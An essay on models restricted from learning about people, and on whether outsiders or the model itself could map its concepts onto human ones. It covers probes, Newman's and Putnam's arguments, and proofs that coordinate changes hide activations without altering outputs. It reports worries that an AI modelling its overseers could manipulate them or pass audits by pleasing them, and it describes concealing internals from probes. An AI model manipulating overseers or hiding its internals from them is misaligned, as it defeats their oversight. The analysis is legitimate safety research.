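# Who relates a restricted AI's concepts to human ones: an outside attacker or the model itself

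## A restricted model, its concepts and the wish to keep them apart from human ones

A restricted model is an AI system that its developers train on a limited technical domain, such as protein structures or the load on a power grid, and keep from learning about people. It still forms concepts, and some of them will probably correspond to things that people have words for. An outsider with a copy of the model, whether a thief or a legitimate overseer, could work out the correspondence. The model itself could also do so if it later receives text or data about humans.

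Restriction comes in degrees, and the mildest kind removes a single dangerous topic. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), one team removed stand-ins for dangerous content, such as material related to bioweapons, from the data it used to train versions of an open-source model. These models were worse at producing harmful information and did just as well on most other tasks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents such filtering as a safeguard that resists tampering even in models that anyone can download. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Martin Skladany wants lawmakers to go further and ban behavioural economics and neuroscience from training data, so that chatbots are not trained on research about loss aversion or herd behaviour. He concedes that an AI might still infer these weaknesses from the way people communicate.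 His proposal would also leave nearly all other human writing in the training data, whereas a fully restricted model is trained on no human writing.

### Why leave people out

*Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post by Kumar and Garrabrant, makes the fullest case for keeping an AI's concepts apart from human ones. The two researchers, who have ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use "human model" to mean anything in an AI that represents human preferences, thinking or behaviour, even a simple predictor of whether people would approve of an outcome.

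Kumar and Garrabrant's first worry is about auditing. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and planners test it on made-up city data before using it for the real city. The designs and the arguments for them look good. If the AI knows about transport and nothing about planners, a design that looks good probably is good. If the AI also has an accurate picture of what planners approve of, its search can succeed just by finding designs that please them, so looking good is weaker evidence of being good. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the more mutual information a system's outputs share with the human judgement used to audit them, the less independent the audit is. Keeping information about people out of the AI doesn't remove the problem entirely, because planners who keep debugging the system until they like a design are also selecting for designs that fool them. But that selection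 is weaker, because it acts between versions of the system and not at every step of its optimisation.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary bugs. If a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong in an AI's objective, it seems better for the objective to concern puzzles than human welfare. An AI with a good psychological model of its overseers could infer which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will miss, so a small design error could turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them. If an AI does care about human values, other actors can threaten those values to extort something from it. They add that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be capable of suffering, and that modelling agents might produce agent-like subsystems, though they think the second effect is small.

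Garrabrant later gave a different main reason. In a conversation with Rohin Shah, published in Bensinger's *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (2021), he argued that an overseer might be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but would be very unlikely to tell innocent thoughts about people from manipulative ones, so the overseer should rule out all thoughts about people. Shah was more hopeful about oversight, even though it can itself teach a model about humans, and he thought plans without human models were much less likely to work. Garrabrant's later argument works only if someone can inspect what the model is thinking about.

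Evan Hubinger described STEM AI as one of the eleven proposals in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it reasons about nothing else. Hubinger expected that the best possible STEM problem-solver would, in the limit, acquire goals that put it at odds with humans, so the proposal's safety depends on the model never considering the world where those goals matter. He also warned that a model that reasons only about STEM could still build a second model without that restriction. And a STEM AI can't help align AI with human wishes, because its own safety depends on not reasoning about humans. It could speed up technology, including the technology for building more dangerous AI, without improving the understanding of safety. Hubinger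 still thought that solving problems like protein folding might bring benefits large enough to justify such a narrow system.

In an older variant, described in Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an advanced AI understands material objects and technology but models minds only through an approved class of simple models, much as behaviourist psychologists declined to discuss what went on inside a person's head. Its designers might need, among other things, a reliable way to detect every time the AI is modelling a human, which includes modelling anything that humans have partly affected. That condition is very demanding because it covers traffic, prices, river levels below a dam, and most other data that people would want predicted.

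Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital, doubted that the idea would ever matter. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that its makers could more or less control until it started thinking about people, since such a failure would point to a deep problem that would cause trouble some other way. This second objection seems right about restriction as the only safeguard. It is weaker against restriction as a margin of safety, which is closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant ask for, and they say their arguments are not decisive. Restriction would also make a model a poor judge of whether an action will harm someone. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* proposes a safe predictor that would explain everything from the motion of particles to human behaviour, partly so that it can forecast such harm.

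### Weights, activations, concepts and probes

Suppose a utility trains a small neural network only on hourly electricity demand. The network receives the past four weeks of readings, 672 numbers, and forecasts the next 24 hours. Its data contain no dates, names of days or other words. After training, the engineers notice that one of its internal quantities drops on two days in every seven, matching the weekend. Training favoured a quantity with that rhythm because it made the forecasts better.

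The engineers kept to the restriction, but the demand curve still contained some information about human life. Kumar and Garrabrant anticipated this when they wrote that even seemingly independent tasks leak a little information about their origins in human motivations.

The network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards, such as the factor by which the network multiplies the reading from the same hour a week ago. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes in turning a particular input into a forecast, so they change with the input. The quantity in the example might be 0.9 on a Thursday and 0.2 on a Sunday. Real networks have many activations. For every chess position, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, has 16,384 at the end of each of its twenty main layers.

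A list of activations is also a point in a space with one dimension per activation, so a *concept* can be located in that space. It may be a direction, where moving along it makes the network's state more weekend-like, or it may be a region. If the network tracks the whole weekly cycle, its states might form seven clusters around a ring, and the weekend would be two neighbouring clusters.

Researchers use the word "concept" for both the human side and the model side of the correspondence, which can be confusing. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a function that people define on the input, such as one that returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a unit of knowledge that the researchers represent as a vector inside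 the network. In the electricity example, the calendar supplies a concept of the first kind and the dip is a concept of the second kind, but somebody still has to connect them.

The usual tool for that is a *probe*, a small function that a researcher fits to predict a human concept from activations. A linear probe computes

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b,$$

where **z** is the list of activations and the researcher chooses **w** and *b* to match labelled examples. Suppose the electricity network has only three activations and the dip is in the first. An engineer with a calendar labels some days as weekend or weekday and fits a probe, which might come out as **w** = (−1, 0, 0) and *b* = 0.5. On the Sunday it gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, on the Thursday 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and a positive result means "weekend". A linear probe can also separate two neighbouring clusters on the ring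 of seven with one straight cut. It could not pick out Tuesday and Friday together that way, and Schut and colleagues accept that a purely linear method may miss some concepts.

AlphaZero is a good test of whether human concepts can be found in a system that learned without human examples, because it learned chess only by playing itself. McGrath and colleagues took positions from an archive of human games and computed the value of each human concept with functions from the chess engine Stockfish and 116 of their own. They then fitted linear probes to predict these values from AlphaZero's internal layers, using training sets of up to 100,000 positions, and tested the probes on held-out positions. As controls, they fitted probes that took the raw board as input and probes that predicted random targets. They could predict many of the concepts more accurately from the internal layers than from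 the raw board, so the network's computation had made those concepts easier to extract with a linear probe.

This is decent evidence that keeping human data out does not keep human-readable concepts out. I would not generalize far from it, though, because king safety and mobility are facts about chess that any strong player has reason to track. The result doesn't show that a network trained on proteins will contain anything about people. The electricity network has its dip because people's habits shaped the data.

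McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure correlation and cannot establish that AlphaZero uses a concept to choose its moves. What a probe finds also depends on the labels it is given. The engineer's probe finds "weekend" because the engineer labelled weekends, but the dip might track closed offices instead. Checking a public holiday that falls on a Wednesday would distinguish the two. Some of what a network contains may have no human label yet. Schut and colleagues extracted vectors from AlphaZero that carried information missing from human games, turned them into chess puzzles, and gave the puzzles to four top grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four got better at finding the moves it would choose.

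### Reading the internals and hiding them

An overseer of a restricted model has good reason to want probes that work. Both STEM AI and Garrabrant's argument about where to draw the line depend on someone checking that the model stays in its sandbox. An engineer at the utility who finds the dip can tell that the network has learned something about how people live, and can decide whether that is acceptable.

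In other cases the same connection is unwelcome, whether an outside attacker or the model itself makes it. Suppose the utility trains a second network on the demand of single households. Its internal quantities might reveal when a house is empty, and a thief who stole the network and fitted the right probe could use them. The model might also make the connection in its own reasoning. If someone later feeds the electricity network news reports or staff rotas, it might start using the dip in demand to represent what those texts call the weekend. It would then have a first piece of the model of humans that its developers tried to leave out. It would still be very far from manipulating anyone, but the restriction was meant to keep it that far away.

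The overseer wants to read the internals, but nobody wants a thief or the model to connect them to knowledge of people. Obfuscation with a key seems to allow both. Before the network leaves the building, the developer applies a secret, reversible transformation to its internal coordinates and adjusts the weights so that every forecast stays the same. The dip, which used to be in the first activation, is now spread across all three and mixed with whatever else they carry. The transformation is the key, and the overseer can use it to undo the mixing and apply the old probe.

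Obfuscation removes no information from the network. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a picture, which holds the same information after its pixels are scrambled or it is reversibly encrypted, though people find the original much easier to understand. Any protection obfuscation gives must therefore come from making the information harder for someone to use. Neither the thief, who has the mixed numbers, nor the model has the key, but the model still produces the same forecasts. This raises the question of which of them hiding the internals helps against. Research on privacy and model theft bears on the thief, and research on how networks trained on several languages come to share concepts bears on the model, but there seems to be no published work that treats the two together.

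## What the outside party and the model itself each have to do

An outside party who wants to read the electricity network knows what a weekend is but has to find where the network represents it. The network already uses the weekend dip in every forecast and lacks only a human word to attach to it.

### Two definitions

Write **z**(*x*) for the activations that the model computes from a technical input *x*, such as four weeks of demand. Write *c*(*x*) for the value of a human concept on that input, such as 1 if the last day fell on a weekend and 0 if it didn't. An *outside mapping* is a function *g* that someone other than the model holds, and for which

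$$g(\mathbf{z}(x)) \approx c(x)$$

on the inputs that matter to them. The engineer's probe is an example. The function can be nonlinear, and it needn't cover the whole network, since a burglar only cares about "nobody is home". Someone who knows which direction in the activations means "weekend" can also push the activations along it, and so make the network treat a Thursday as a Sunday.

For *internal linking*, suppose the utility adds a text input to the network and keeps training it. Let *u* be an internal quantity that the network already computes from demand, here the dip. Let *t* be a piece of human-side material that describes the same situation as *x*, such as a staff notice for that Sunday. The model has linked *u* to the human concept when

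$$u(\mathbf{z}(t)) \approx u(\mathbf{z}(x))$$

and its outputs depend on *u* in both cases. The notice then has the same effect on the dip as the demand curve would have, and whatever the network learned to do with the dip now works for the notice too.

The condition about outputs matters because the network could learn a route from the word "Sunday" to a lower forecast, one that bypasses the dip. Its forecasts might look the same. Engineers could test for this by holding the dip fixed and checking whether the word still changes the forecast. If it does, the network has at least one route that doesn't use the old concept.

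*Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. People decide whether something is a tree by a procedure that a good fake can fool. A system that predicts people benefits from modelling that procedure, including its mistakes, and may store its own best guess about the object separately. The same could happen in the electricity network. When a public holiday falls on a Wednesday, the dip in demand appears but nobody calls the day a weekend, so a network that has to predict both demand and newspaper wording may benefit from representing the dip and the weekend separately. The post is a quick conjecture about far more capable systems, and its author allows that some concepts may be universal enough for the mapping to be easy to learn. Even so, a model may not link its concepts to human ones as soon as it gets human text.

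| | Outside mapping | Internal linking |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | A thief, an overseer or another AI | The model |
| Starts with | Human concepts, plus the model's activations, weights or a running copy | Concepts it already uses in its technical work |
| Lacks | The meaning of the activations | Human-side material |
| Must produce | A function from activations to human concepts | An internal quantity that serves both technical data and human material |
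| Possible harm | Someone reads private facts or steers the model | The model can apply its knowledge to people |

The harms differ in who gains an ability. A thief who maps the household network learns when a house is empty, but the network's own abilities don't change. After internal linking, the network might use a family's messages to predict the family's demand, or use the demand to infer what the messages leave out, even if no outsider has learned anything.

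### What linking does not require

Internal linking doesn't require a model to report its own activations, for example by stating that the first one is now at 0.2. Nor does it require the model to read its own weights, which would mean receiving the file of stored numbers as data. The electricity network can do neither, because it outputs only 24 forecasts. It could still link the dip to the word "weekend", because training would connect the two by adjusting the computation, which doesn't require the network to describe that computation.

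A person who learns that *Wochenende* is German for "weekend" attaches a new word to a concept they already have. They don't know which neurons are involved, and a brain scan wouldn't help them learn the word. A model could also report its first activation correctly every day without connecting the number to weekends. So proving that a model cannot inspect its own internals would not settle whether it can link them to human concepts.

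### Shared structure

Both tasks require the two sets of concepts to have something in common. If the network had never distinguished weekends from other days of low demand, no function of its activations could reliably pick out weekends, and the model would have no concept of weekends to link to the human one.

Researchers disagree about how much AI concepts will have in common with human ones. Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), expects most human concepts to translate into a strong AI's internal terms. He gives the opposite view, which he attributes to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps a 10–20% chance of being right. On that view, a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit in the system. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, but that he expects larger differences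 for concepts that depend on the mind that holds them, such as "easy to understand".

Both were discussing systems much stronger than a demand forecaster. But if Yudkowsky is right, a restricted model's concepts of physical regularities should be the easiest to match with human ones. The weekly rhythm of demand would then be easier to match than "annoying to customers", because it is closer to a physical regularity.

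### Why structure can run out

If the network does share a lot of structure with human concepts, could someone match the two using structure alone, with no labelled example? Philosophers have argued about a version of this question for nearly a century. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that people can know only the structure of the unperceived world. The mathematician Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would amount to knowing almost nothing.

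Newman counts two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. For example, a group of people, some of whom are acquainted, has the same structure as a map with a dot for each person and a line between each acquainted pair. If someone claims only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, any collection with the right number of members can satisfy the claim, because one can list the pairs that the structure calls for and let the list be the relation. Requiring the relation to be "real" doesn't help much. Once Newman names four events *a*, α, β and γ, the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" holds between *a* and each of the others, and between no other pair. The claim is informative only if the relation is specified in advance.

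An outside party faces the same danger if they may choose what counts as a relation after seeing the activations. They can avoid it by fixing the relation first, for instance as the distance between activation vectors. Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) discuss Newman's objection in connection with their own results in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*. They compared language models' word vectors with brain scans of people who read or heard the same words. In one method, they fitted a rotation from the scans to the word vectors and tested it on words they had left out. In the better cases, the right word was among the ten nearest for about a quarter of the scans, against less than 1% by chance. The similarity is real, because a rotation preserves distances and cannot force an arbitrary match. But Li and colleagues had plenty of anchors,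 since they fitted the rotation using about 950 known pairs of scan and word.

Some philosophers think Newman's objection proves less than it seems to. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that it fails to show that structural claims are uninformative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes a reading on which Russell knows only how many objects there are from one on which he knows how the objects are related but not which is which. Someone who has the geometry of a network's activations is in the second position. They know a lot about how the activations are related but may still be unable to tell which parts of the geometry correspond to which concepts.

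In an example from a footnote in Newman's paper, four people form a ring in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, and D knows A, while the other pairs are strangers. Suppose an outsider finds four internal states in the same arrangement and wants to name them. A can go in any of four places and the others can follow in either direction, so eight assignments preserve who knows whom. An anchor that places A leaves two. Placing B as well leaves only one, whereas placing C wouldn't help, because C is opposite A in both. A few well-chosen anchors can therefore rule out many assignments.

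Extra structure can sometimes replace an anchor. If the electricity network's states form a ring of seven clusters and the two weekend clusters stand out, the ring can still be read in either direction, which swaps Saturday and Sunday. Anyone who sees the order in which the network visits the clusters can tell which is which. But in Egypt the weekend is Friday and Saturday, and a similar demand curve there would give the same ring with every name moved by a day, so someone still has to know which country the data came from.

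### Two quantities with interchangeable roles

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a case with just two concepts. A self-driving car's network detects whether there is a pedestrian (*p*) and whether there is a red light (*r*), and a fixed rule turns these into a decision:

$$\text{stop} = p \lor r,$$

which means that the car stops if either is present. The developers train the network only on whether the car should stop. Now exchange *p* and *r* everywhere. A pedestrian alone becomes a red light alone, and the car still stops. If both or neither are present, nothing changes. No decision that the car makes under this rule can show which quantity deserves the name "pedestrian".

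An outsider who studies only how the network uses the two quantities cannot tell which one represents pedestrians and which represents red lights. Neither can a model that reads only that cars stop for both. The confusion does no damage until the rule changes. Marconato and colleagues imagine adding that in an emergency the car may proceed if there is no pedestrian. In an emergency, a car with the two concepts swapped would mistake a pedestrian at a green light for a red light with no pedestrian, and drive on. A few images with the pedestrians labelled would have prevented this.

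Concepts can also be mismatched without their names being exchanged. The "red light" quantity could respond to both pedestrians and red lights while the "pedestrian" quantity never responds, and every decision under the original rule would still be correct. Xu (2026) points out in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* that even a set of rules with no symmetry may permit more than one solution, so ruling out symmetries doesn't guarantee a unique match.

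Xu also trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, grading them only on the result of arithmetic with those digits. The networks sometimes got the digits wrong and the answer right. All 94 of these errors occurred at a single result, the one produced by multiplying by zero, where the other digit can be anything. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved like zero, the errors moved to multiplication by 7. Twelve other results were also ambiguous under Xu's theory, but no such errors occurred there. These are toy tasks, but they suggest that a gap in the structure permits a wrong match without making one likely. Training itself may favour either the right match or the wrong one.

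### Can more text settle the matter?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that even a complete list of true sentences doesn't determine what their words refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) sets out his permutation argument with the sentence "A cat is on a mat". Putnam defines *cats\** and *mats\** so that, in the actual world, cherries are cats\* and trees are mats\*, and so that "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is true in exactly the same possible worlds as the original sentence. If "cat" refers to cats\* and "mat" to mats\*, the original sentence keeps its truth value in every possible world. Every other predicate in the language can be reinterpreted in a similar way. Putnam didn't believe that reference is really this indeterminate. PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* explains that he meant the result as a reductio of metaphysical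 realism, the view that the world is as it is independently of how anyone takes it to be.

David Lewis and Michael Devitt answered Putnam that words refer to things because some relation actually holds between them. Putnam can reinterpret any sentence that describes this relation, but reinterpreting the sentence doesn't make the relation hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers seem to side with Lewis, though newer versions of Putnam's argument keep the question open.

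The reply suggests what can serve as an anchor for a restricted model. A "closed today" notice that arrives with that day's demand curve ties the words to something the model already represents. Another article about weekends only adds structure, which may or may not break a symmetry.

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, draws a much stronger conclusion. He imagines two communities that share no concepts but have identical vocabularies and word statistics. A language model trained on one community's text could not determine which community's concepts its words stand for, so he infers that language models understand nothing they say. But his argument requires only that such a coincidence be possible, however improbable, so it shows that word statistics cannot guarantee a match. A very likely match would be enough for a thief, and training doesn't require certainty either.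 Large vocabularies with uneven statistics probably have few convincing doubles, whereas small sets such as *p* and *r* very often have them.

An anchor may also exist without helping either party. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) argues that a language model's words can refer to things because of the natural history of its inputs, even if the model has no access to that history. By the same reasoning, the dip might already be about people's weeks, because people's weeks produced the demand data. But that wouldn't give the engineer a probe or let the network connect the dip with a word.

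### Stored numbers or function

Obfuscation doesn't change a model's function, meaning what it does with any input, so it makes sense to ask whether each party works from the model's stored numbers or through its function.

Suppose a thief taps the line between two computers that jointly run the household network, and gets activations but no inputs or weights. A probe stolen along with the activations would work immediately on the original coordinates but fail on hidden ones. Without a probe, the thief has to look for clusters and rhythms in the activations, and may find an anchor in something the obfuscation doesn't cover, such as when each message was sent.

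A thief with the entire model can make anchors. They run it on demand curves from houses they know to be occupied or empty, record the activations, and fit a new probe. It doesn't matter which coordinates the activations are in, because the thief can generate a labelled example in those coordinates from every labelled curve they have. Hiding the internals therefore breaks old probes but doesn't prevent the thief from fitting new ones, provided they can get the labels. The thief could also ignore the activations and guess from the forecasts that a house is empty. That wouldn't count as an outside mapping under the definition above, but the family would be no better off.

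An attacker might instead feed the model human text, or fine-tune it on text paired with demand data. The attacker then supplies the human material, and the model links it to its own concepts. The attacker doesn't need to understand the model's activations because they work through its inputs and outputs. Fine-tuning is a partial exception, because it adjusts the stored weights and a change of coordinates can affect how training proceeds. A more basic obstacle is that the electricity network has no language. The attacker would have to add a text input and teach the network a good deal before there was anything to link.

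A second AI that reads the restricted model's activations is an outside party, however capable it is. The restricted model learns nothing from the second AI's translations as long as it doesn't receive them. If the translations are fed back to it as input, they are human-side material with the anchors attached, and the model may start linking its own concepts to human ones. If the two systems are permanently connected and act together, it makes more sense to count them as one model that already contains both sets of concepts.

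The overseer with the key also works from the stored numbers. But the key doesn't translate those numbers into human concepts, so an overseer who has the key but no probe is in the same position as the engineer was before labelling any days.

A model that is allowed to read its own weight file is in the same position as an outside party when it does so. It receives the file as data, in the same hidden coordinates a thief would see and without the key, so obfuscation can hinder it as it would a thief. The model computes with those weights all the time, but that doesn't enable it to identify which number in the file has to do with weekends, just as having a brain doesn't enable someone to read a scan of it. The model can still link the dip to a word in the ordinary way, without opening the file.

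## Invertible changes of internal coordinates

A one-line proof shows that obfuscation leaves the electricity network's forecasts unchanged on every input, including inputs that the engineers never tested.

### Why every output stays the same

Cut the network at some layer. Write *h* for everything before the cut, so that *h*(*x*) is the list of activations there, and *g* for everything after it. The whole network computes

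$$f(x) = g(h(x)).$$

Now pick any invertible function *T* on lists of activations. Invertible means that no two lists give the same result, so *T*⁻¹ can always recover the original list. The changed network computes *T*(*h*(*x*)) before the cut and applies *T*⁻¹ followed by *g* after it. Its output is

$$\tilde f(x) = g\big(T^{-1}(T(h(x)))\big) = g(h(x)) = f(x).$$

This line holds for any *x*. If the network accepts text, the two versions respond identically to a staff notice or a family's messages, just as they do to a demand curve. The same is true of long inputs, so the changed version can learn whatever the original can from a long document while its weights stay fixed. Each step leaves the function unchanged, so the developer can repeat it at other layers with other transformations.

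The later layers also lose no information. If they could compute a quantity *r* from the old activations, they can compute *r*∘*T*⁻¹ from the new ones and get the same number. For example, if the network has already linked the dip *u* to the word "weekend", then in the changed network *u*∘*T*⁻¹ takes the same values that *u* took, for both notices and demand curves, and the outputs depend on it in the same way. Scrambling therefore neither breaks existing links nor creates new ones, though this doesn't establish whether further training would go the same way in both versions.

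A probe *p* also has a counterpart, *p*∘*T*⁻¹. The network has *T*⁻¹ built into its weights, but a thief would need the key or a way to work out the counterpart from examples.

Agreement on every input is a much stronger property than agreement on a test set. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) reserve the term "functional symmetry" for weight changes that preserve the output on all inputs, as distinct from changes that preserve it only on particular data. Changes of the second kind are easy to construct. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) choose as many hidden units as there are inputs in a batch, alter some other unit freely, and adjust the chosen units' outgoing weights to cancel the effect on that batch. If the batch consisted of demand curves, a developer who compared the two versions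 only on those curves would see no difference, but the altered network might respond quite differently to a newspaper article.

### A network with two activations

Take a tiny network with two inputs, two activations and one output. Its first layer multiplies the input by

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix},$$

so the input *x* = (2, 1) gives the activations *h* = (2 + 1, 2 − 1) = (3, 1). The output weights are *v* = (2, −1), and the output is 2·3 − 1·1 = 5.

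The developer picks a secret matrix and works out its inverse:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The shipped network contains neither of them. It contains only the products

$$TW = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad vT^{-1} = (3,\,-4).$$

On the same input the new activations are (7, 4), and the output is 3·7 − 4·4 = 5, as before.

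Suppose an engineer had a probe (1, 0), which reads the first activation. It used to return 3 and now returns 7. An overseer with the key can multiply the probe by *T*⁻¹ to get (1, −1), which returns 7 − 4 = 3. The overseer could instead unscramble the activations with *T*⁻¹, which turns (7, 4) back into (3, 1), and then use the old probe.

| Input | Old activations | New activations | Output of both versions | Right reading | Old probe on new activations | Converted probe |
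|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (7, 4) | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The old probe happens to be right in the last row. Someone using an out-of-date probe gets plausible numbers, some of them correct, and no sign of which ones are wrong.

### What real networks allow

The example works for any invertible matrix because there is no nonlinear step between *W* and *v*. Most networks have one there, often a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

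With a ReLU added to the example, the two versions compute different functions, but a test on (2, 1) wouldn't reveal it. All the activations are positive on that input, so both versions still give 5. On (0, 1), the ReLU changes the original network's activations from (1, −1) to (1, 0), and the output is 2. The changed network's activations are already (1, 0), so the ReLU leaves them unchanged and the output is 3.

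The proof still holds, but it requires *T* to act on the activations after the ReLU, and the developer applied it before. Applying it afterwards would take an extra multiplication, and anyone who looked just before that multiplication would see the old activations. To hide the internals without adding a step, the developer needs a *T* that gives the same result whether it is applied before or after the ReLU.

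A developer can permute the units in a ReLU layer without changing the network's output, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, because the ReLU treats every unit alike. The developer can also rescale a unit by a positive factor. Multiplying its incoming weights by 10 multiplies its activation by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change. A negative factor would fail because it would switch which inputs the ReLU sets to zero. Zhao and colleagues list the changes that other components allow. With tanh, another common nonlinearity, a developer can flip a unit's sign but can't rescale it, and between two purely linear layers, any invertible matrix works.

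Their list may be incomplete for many architectures. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, permutations and sign flips are the only changes that preserve a tanh network's function. ReLU networks can allow other changes. For example, ReLU(*ax* + *b*) is zero for every *x* when *a* = 0 and *b* is either 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns one setting into the other.

#### Attention

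Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, offer more room. In their attention layers, each position in the input produces a query vector *q* and a key vector *k* (this "key" has nothing to do with the secret one). The dot product of a query with a key determines how much one position draws on another. If the developer multiplies all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by the transposed inverse of Λ, every dot product stays the same:

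$$(\Lambda q)\cdot(\Lambda^{-\top}k) = q\cdot k.$$

The simplest case is doubling the queries and halving the keys. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) allows only rotations because it multiplies queries and keys by the same matrix. Multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its transposed inverse gives the larger family.

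Each attention head also produces value vectors, takes a weighted average of them, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Averaging is linear, so the developer can apply any invertible matrix to the values and undo it in the output matrix.

Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, counted the independent adjustments of this sort that leave a model's function unchanged. For the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, he found 1,473,409, equal to about 1.3% of the parameter count. Most come from the attention heads, and the rest come from a rotation shared by the whole network. A secret key for that model could therefore contain over a million numbers, though a long key isn't necessarily hard to recover.

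Many newer models leave less freedom in the queries and keys because they use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the position in the text. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that Λ must then commute with all these rotations. If every pair rotates at a different rate, the developer can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. A head with 128 coordinates then has 128 adjustable numbers instead of 16,384.

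#### The residual stream

A transformer's layers pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each position that every layer reads from and adds to. A concept available to many layers is usually represented in this stream, so an outside party has good reason to look for it there, and a developer has good reason to hide it.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) showed in *SliceGPT* that a developer can rotate the entire residual stream, though their aim was to compress models rather than conceal them. They rotated the activations so that the least important directions came last, then cut those directions off. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B and OPT 66B while keeping 99% of the models' performance on standard tasks. The cutting reduces accuracy somewhat, but the rotation alone does not.

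The obstacle is the normalization step applied to the stream before each layer. In RMSNorm, this step divides the vector by its size. Take the vector (3, 4), which has length 5 and normalizes to (0.6, 0.8) if one divides by the length. A quarter turn makes it (−4, 3), which normalizes to (−0.8, 0.6), the quarter turn of (0.6, 0.8). The result is therefore the same whether one rotates or normalizes first. The matrix *T* from the earlier example would stretch some vectors more than others, so normalization would remove a different factor from each, and no fixed set of later weights could restore these factors.

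To apply a rotation *Q*, the developer multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream (including the one that turns input words into vectors) by *Q*, and builds the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from it. Each layer then receives the same numbers as before. Mirror reflections work equally well, and "rotation" includes them from here on.

Real normalization layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, called a *gain*, after the division. A rotation mixes the coordinates, so the gains would then multiply the wrong things. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving the gains into the weights of the layer that reads next. For LayerNorm, an older normalization step that also subtracts the average of the coordinates, the developer must also build the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. Neither rearrangement changes the model's output. The method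 fails in some designs. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyzes models that normalize a layer's result and multiply it by gains just before adding it to the stream. In these models, no reading matrix follows the gains to absorb them.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, worked out which changes are still possible if the gains stay where they are. With RMSNorm, a developer can reorder the coordinates and flip the sign of any of them. LayerNorm only allows flipping all the signs at once, because flipping a single one would change the average. Sweeney applied random permitted changes to seven models, and the output scores moved by at most 0.000128, which is rounding error. When he flipped individual signs in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, the scores moved by as much as 105.8.

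The residual stream passes through the whole network, so all the layers must share one rotation unless an extra matrix is added on the path between them, as in SliceGPT. Using a different rotation for each layer may add little protection for a developer with something to hide, because the extra matrix converts one layer's coordinates into the next layer's and is included in the shipped model. Anyone who learned the rotation at one layer could therefore calculate the others.

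*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses the same freedom to combine separately trained models, and *ARO* (2026) uses it to design training algorithms. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also allows the rotation to map the stream into a space with more dimensions, again without changing the output. A developer could use that to hide a model's internals inside a wider network.

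### What survives

How much a change of coordinates hides depends on what the outside party wants to measure.

| Change of coordinates | Does a single unit still carry what a single unit carried before? | Distances and angles | Can some linear probe still read the concept? | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | Yes, at another position | Kept | Yes | Kept |
| Positive rescaling of single units | Yes, on another scale | Not in general | Yes | Kept |
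| Rotation | Not in general | Kept | Yes | Kept |
| Any invertible linear map | Not in general | Not in general | Yes | Kept |
| Any invertible map | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general | Kept |

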